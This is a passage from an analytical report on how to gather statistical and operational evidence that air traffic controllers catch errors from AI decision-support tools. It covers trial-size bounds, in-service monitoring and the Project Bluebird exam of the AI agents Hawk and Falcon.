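Suppose users have the same probability, p, of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, since a higher failure rate would probably have produced at least one failure:

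(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Sixty runs without a failure therefore support only the claim that users fail less than 5% of the time. To support a bound of 1 in 100,000, the applicant would need about 300,000 runs without a failure. At half an hour per run, the testing would occupy 100 controllers for about a year.

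The approximation is too high for very small trials, but the exact figures are not reassuring either. If each of the eight controllers in the Alicante simulation had received one wrong order and noticed it, the upper bound would still have been 31%.

The 60 runs are also not always independent. If 12 controllers do five runs each, a careful controller is likely to do well in all five. Statisticians can allow for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per person and r is the correlation between one person's results. With a correlation of 0.25, the 60 runs provide only about as much information as 30 independent ones, and the bound rises to 10%. Recruiting more controllers is therefore usually better than giving the same ones more runs.

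Small trials are much better at finding common problems than at proving that rare ones are absent. The table gives the chance that a trial reveals a problem at least once.

| How often the problem occurs | 8 independent trials | 60 independent trials |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time | 94% | Nearly 100% |
| 10% of the time | 57% | 99.8% |
| 1% of the time | 8% | 45% |
| 1 time in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.6% |

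A failure is often more informative than a success. If one crew misreads a display, that proves the mistake is possible, and the crew may be able to explain it afterwards. SafeOPS needed only five controllers to discover that a false go-around warning can cause a go-around. An evaluator who reported only the number of safe runs would leave out most of what we can learn from a small trial.

An applicant can also get more from a limited number of human trials by testing the software separately. Suppose the developers run 30,000 independent traffic situations through a tool and find no dangerous suggestions, which gives an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the tool's error rate. The evaluators then show users 60 deliberately wrong suggestions, and the users catch them all, which gives an upper bound of 5% on missed errors. Multiplying the two bounds gives 5 in a million for the rate at which the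 tool makes a dangerous suggestion and the user misses it.

This is far better than the 5% from 60 ordinary runs. However, each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, so the applicant can claim the combined result with at least 90% confidence rather than 95%.

The developers found no dangerous suggestions in 30,000 situations, so the evaluators had to guess what real ones would look like when they made up errors for the trial. Real errors may be harder to spot, or may occur mainly in traffic that also confuses people. Users who see 60 errors in a few days are also likely to be unusually watchful. The 5% bound therefore applies only to errors like those in the trial and to users who are equally alert.

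Kirwan suggests simulations that last months instead of days or weeks, so that researchers can watch people's habits change as they get used to an AI system. Simulations this long would directly address the alertness problem, but few providers could spare enough controllers for them. An applicant might instead recruit people who had already used an earlier version of the tool for months.

Stroeve and colleagues propose simulating the people too, which makes it easier to get large numbers of runs. A computer model could vary how quickly pilots and controllers react and run the same scenario many thousands of times. It can show how several small delays combine to cause a runway incursion. But if its developers assume that controllers notice 95% of wrong orders, running the model 300,000 times does not test that assumption.

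Applicants have little guidance on how much of this evidence is enough. After the 737 MAX accidents, aviation authorities asked two committees of SAE International, the standards body, to address how safety assessments use assumptions about people. Neogi and colleagues reported in 2025 that a subcommittee had begun drafting reports, but no well-established industry document yet covered how to validate those assumptions or what evidence would justify them. The compliance process for 25.1302 leaves the number of crews in a trial to the applicant and the authority, so two authorities could reasonably reach different decisions on the same trial.

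### What monitoring in service adds

Once a tool is in use, the number of suggestions grows quickly. If controllers at 50 working positions use it for 12 hours a day and receive 20 suggestions an hour at each position, they will see 12,000 suggestions a day, or 300,000 in 25 days.

However, a month without an accident does not mean 300,000 successes, because a controller may accept a wrong suggestion and correct it later, or the traffic may happen to leave enough room. To learn how well users catch errors, the provider has to record which suggestions they accepted, changed or rejected, and ask other controllers to judge a sample of the suggestions. The reviewers should not know what the original controller did, because they may be reluctant to call a colleague's decision wrong.

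If one suggestion in 1,000 is wrong, users will see about 360 wrong ones in 30 days. If they accept 5% of these, they will accept about 18. If they become less careful and accept 10%, they will accept about 36, a large enough change for the provider to notice. A unit with only one position would need more than four years to collect as much evidence. Small units may therefore have to pool their records, although differences in their traffic could then hide a problem at one of them. The provider will also have to review many correct suggestions to find the wrong ones, so even a large unit may have to settle for a less precise estimate.

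Level 9, the highest on the framework's human readiness scale, requires systematic monitoring of how people and the system perform in operation. Kirwan considers the first 6 to 12 months especially important because most AI systems keep learning. EASA's proposal rules out systems that learn in service, but his advice still makes sense for fixed systems because their users keep learning. A controller may check every suggestion in the first month and hardly any by the tenth, so monitoring should continue well beyond the first year.

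A disadvantage of monitoring is that passengers are already on board while the provider gathers evidence. The provider can reduce the risk by first running the tool without showing its output to controllers, then introducing it in light traffic. The first stage tests only the software, while the second also tests how controllers use it, though not in the busiest periods. The provider should therefore raise the traffic limit gradually and decide in advance which results would stop the increase.

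Logs also cannot replace honest reports from users. Kirwan describes a legal bind in which controllers may have to explain to a court why they did not recognise bad AI advice before following it, or why they ignored good advice. European aviation law supports a "just culture", in which people can report honest mistakes without punishment, but Kirwan expects unions to worry that courts will still prosecute their members.

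Stroeve and colleagues found the same uncertainty about the tower assistant. They could not rule out an "unacceptable" rating for responsibility or for liability, partly because a controller might be liable after following a wrong suggestion. The provider had also not yet defined how it would monitor risk and learn from operations with AI. A controller who fears prosecution has a reason not to report a near miss, and when near misses go unreported, the provider loses some of its best evidence about how people and the tool fail together.

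### Giving a machine the trainee's exam

Authorities assess new controllers through training and examinations rather than 300,000 test sessions. Experts judge how the candidate works as well as what happens to the aircraft. Project Bluebird has adapted this approach to AI agents that control traffic themselves. These agents go beyond decision support, but the exam is relevant to decision support because it provides a lot of evidence from very few runs.

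Carvell and colleagues based their Machine Basic Training on the first stage of NATS's course for area controllers. That stage lasts five months and includes about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector. Developers may use the practice exercises as often as they like, but the test exercises stay hidden, as they do for human trainees. The researchers rebuilt the exercises in their own simulator and compared the aircraft's paths with those in the college's simulator. In the three test exercises, 92% to 100% of aircraft stayed within 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet of their original paths, and the researchers examined the exceptions by hand.

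The agent controls traffic in three 30-minute tests while an instructor watches. The instructor grades four competencies (safety, controlling, planning and coordination) and gives reasons in a written report. An assessor then considers the reports as a whole and decides whether each competency is satisfactory, and the agent passes only if all four are. Small, isolated errors seldom cause a failure, but repeated errors or poor technique can.

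This kind of exam is only useful if instructors agree in their judgments. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 scenarios, some controlled by human trainees and some by agents. The average Spearman correlation between instructors' rankings was 0.59, and Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group, was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement on both measures. Agreement was clearly lower when the researchers shuffled the grades at random. The instructors graded agents about as consistently as trainees, although an agent's style could have been harder to judge.

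The researchers call this strong agreement, but "moderate" seems fairer. Beating random grades is a low standard, and the two figures are nearly the same evidence, since a Kendall's W of 0.64 among seven instructors implies an average Spearman correlation of about 0.58. Both measure whether instructors rank performances in the same order, not whether they would fail the same candidates. The assessor's review of the written reasons should help, as would using three instructors for each test. By a standard formula, averaging their grades would raise the reliability from 0.59 to about 0.81.

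The exam tested two agents, Hawk and Falcon. Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing experts and studying training materials. Falcon uses an optimisation program that searches for efficient flight paths within safety limits. Neither is a neural network trained on past traffic, so the results provide little evidence of how well the exam works for that kind of system. The table shows which competencies the assessor judged satisfactory.

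| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Falcon did well at coordination because its program had to deliver each aircraft to the agreed level at the sector's exit. Hawk missed that level three times in its first set of tests. The developers used the assessor's comments to revise Hawk's rules, and in August every aircraft left at the right level. Hawk also began to detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. Neither agent had passed by August, the date of the latest grades the researchers report.

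Hawk failed on safety although it never lost separation, meaning that it never let aircraft come too close to each other. The assessor noted one unsafe clearance and six occasions on which Hawk did not ensure separation. Ensuring separation means giving instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if the controller gave no more instructions and the flight did not go exactly as predicted.

An automated agent might clear an aircraft to climb through another's level because it predicts that they will pass seven miles apart. If the pilot reacts slowly or the wind changes, the gap may be too small. A trainee controller learns to stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until the two have passed. Both methods may keep the aircraft safely apart, but only the first depends on an accurate prediction.

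With this distinction, examiners can learn more from an exam than from a count of losses. Three independent runs without a loss of separation give an upper bound of 63% on the chance of a loss in each run, which is almost useless. In the same runs, an expert can identify decisions that worked only because nothing unexpected happened. In a trial of a decision support tool, an instructor could likewise record a fault when a controller accepts a suggestion without looking at the crossing traffic, even if the suggestion turns out to be good.

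The exam has important limits as evidence about people and machines together. Carvell and colleagues excluded two of the course's six competencies, communication and human factors. The agents sent instructions through software instead of speaking on the radio, and could send several at once. For human trainees, the human factors grade covers things such as attitude and recovery from mistakes. The researchers plan to work out what the equivalent should be for a machine.

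The agents also worked alone, so a pass would show that an agent could control simple traffic to a trainee's standard, but not that a controller could supervise it, understand its plan or take over from it. Even for a human, the Basic course is only an early step towards a licence, and an agent's success with one conflict is weaker evidence than a trainee's that it can handle similar ones. Developers who revise an agent after each set of comments will also need new exercises, or they may fix only the faults that the old ones exposed.

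A fairly small change could make the exam a test of the controller and Hawk together. A qualified controller would supervise Hawk through the same kind of exercise, and an instructor would record how many of its unsafe clearances the controller noticed and corrected. Hawk would suit this test because its faults are real, so nobody would have to invent errors for the controller to find. Its faults are also hard to notice, since the aircraft stayed apart every time.
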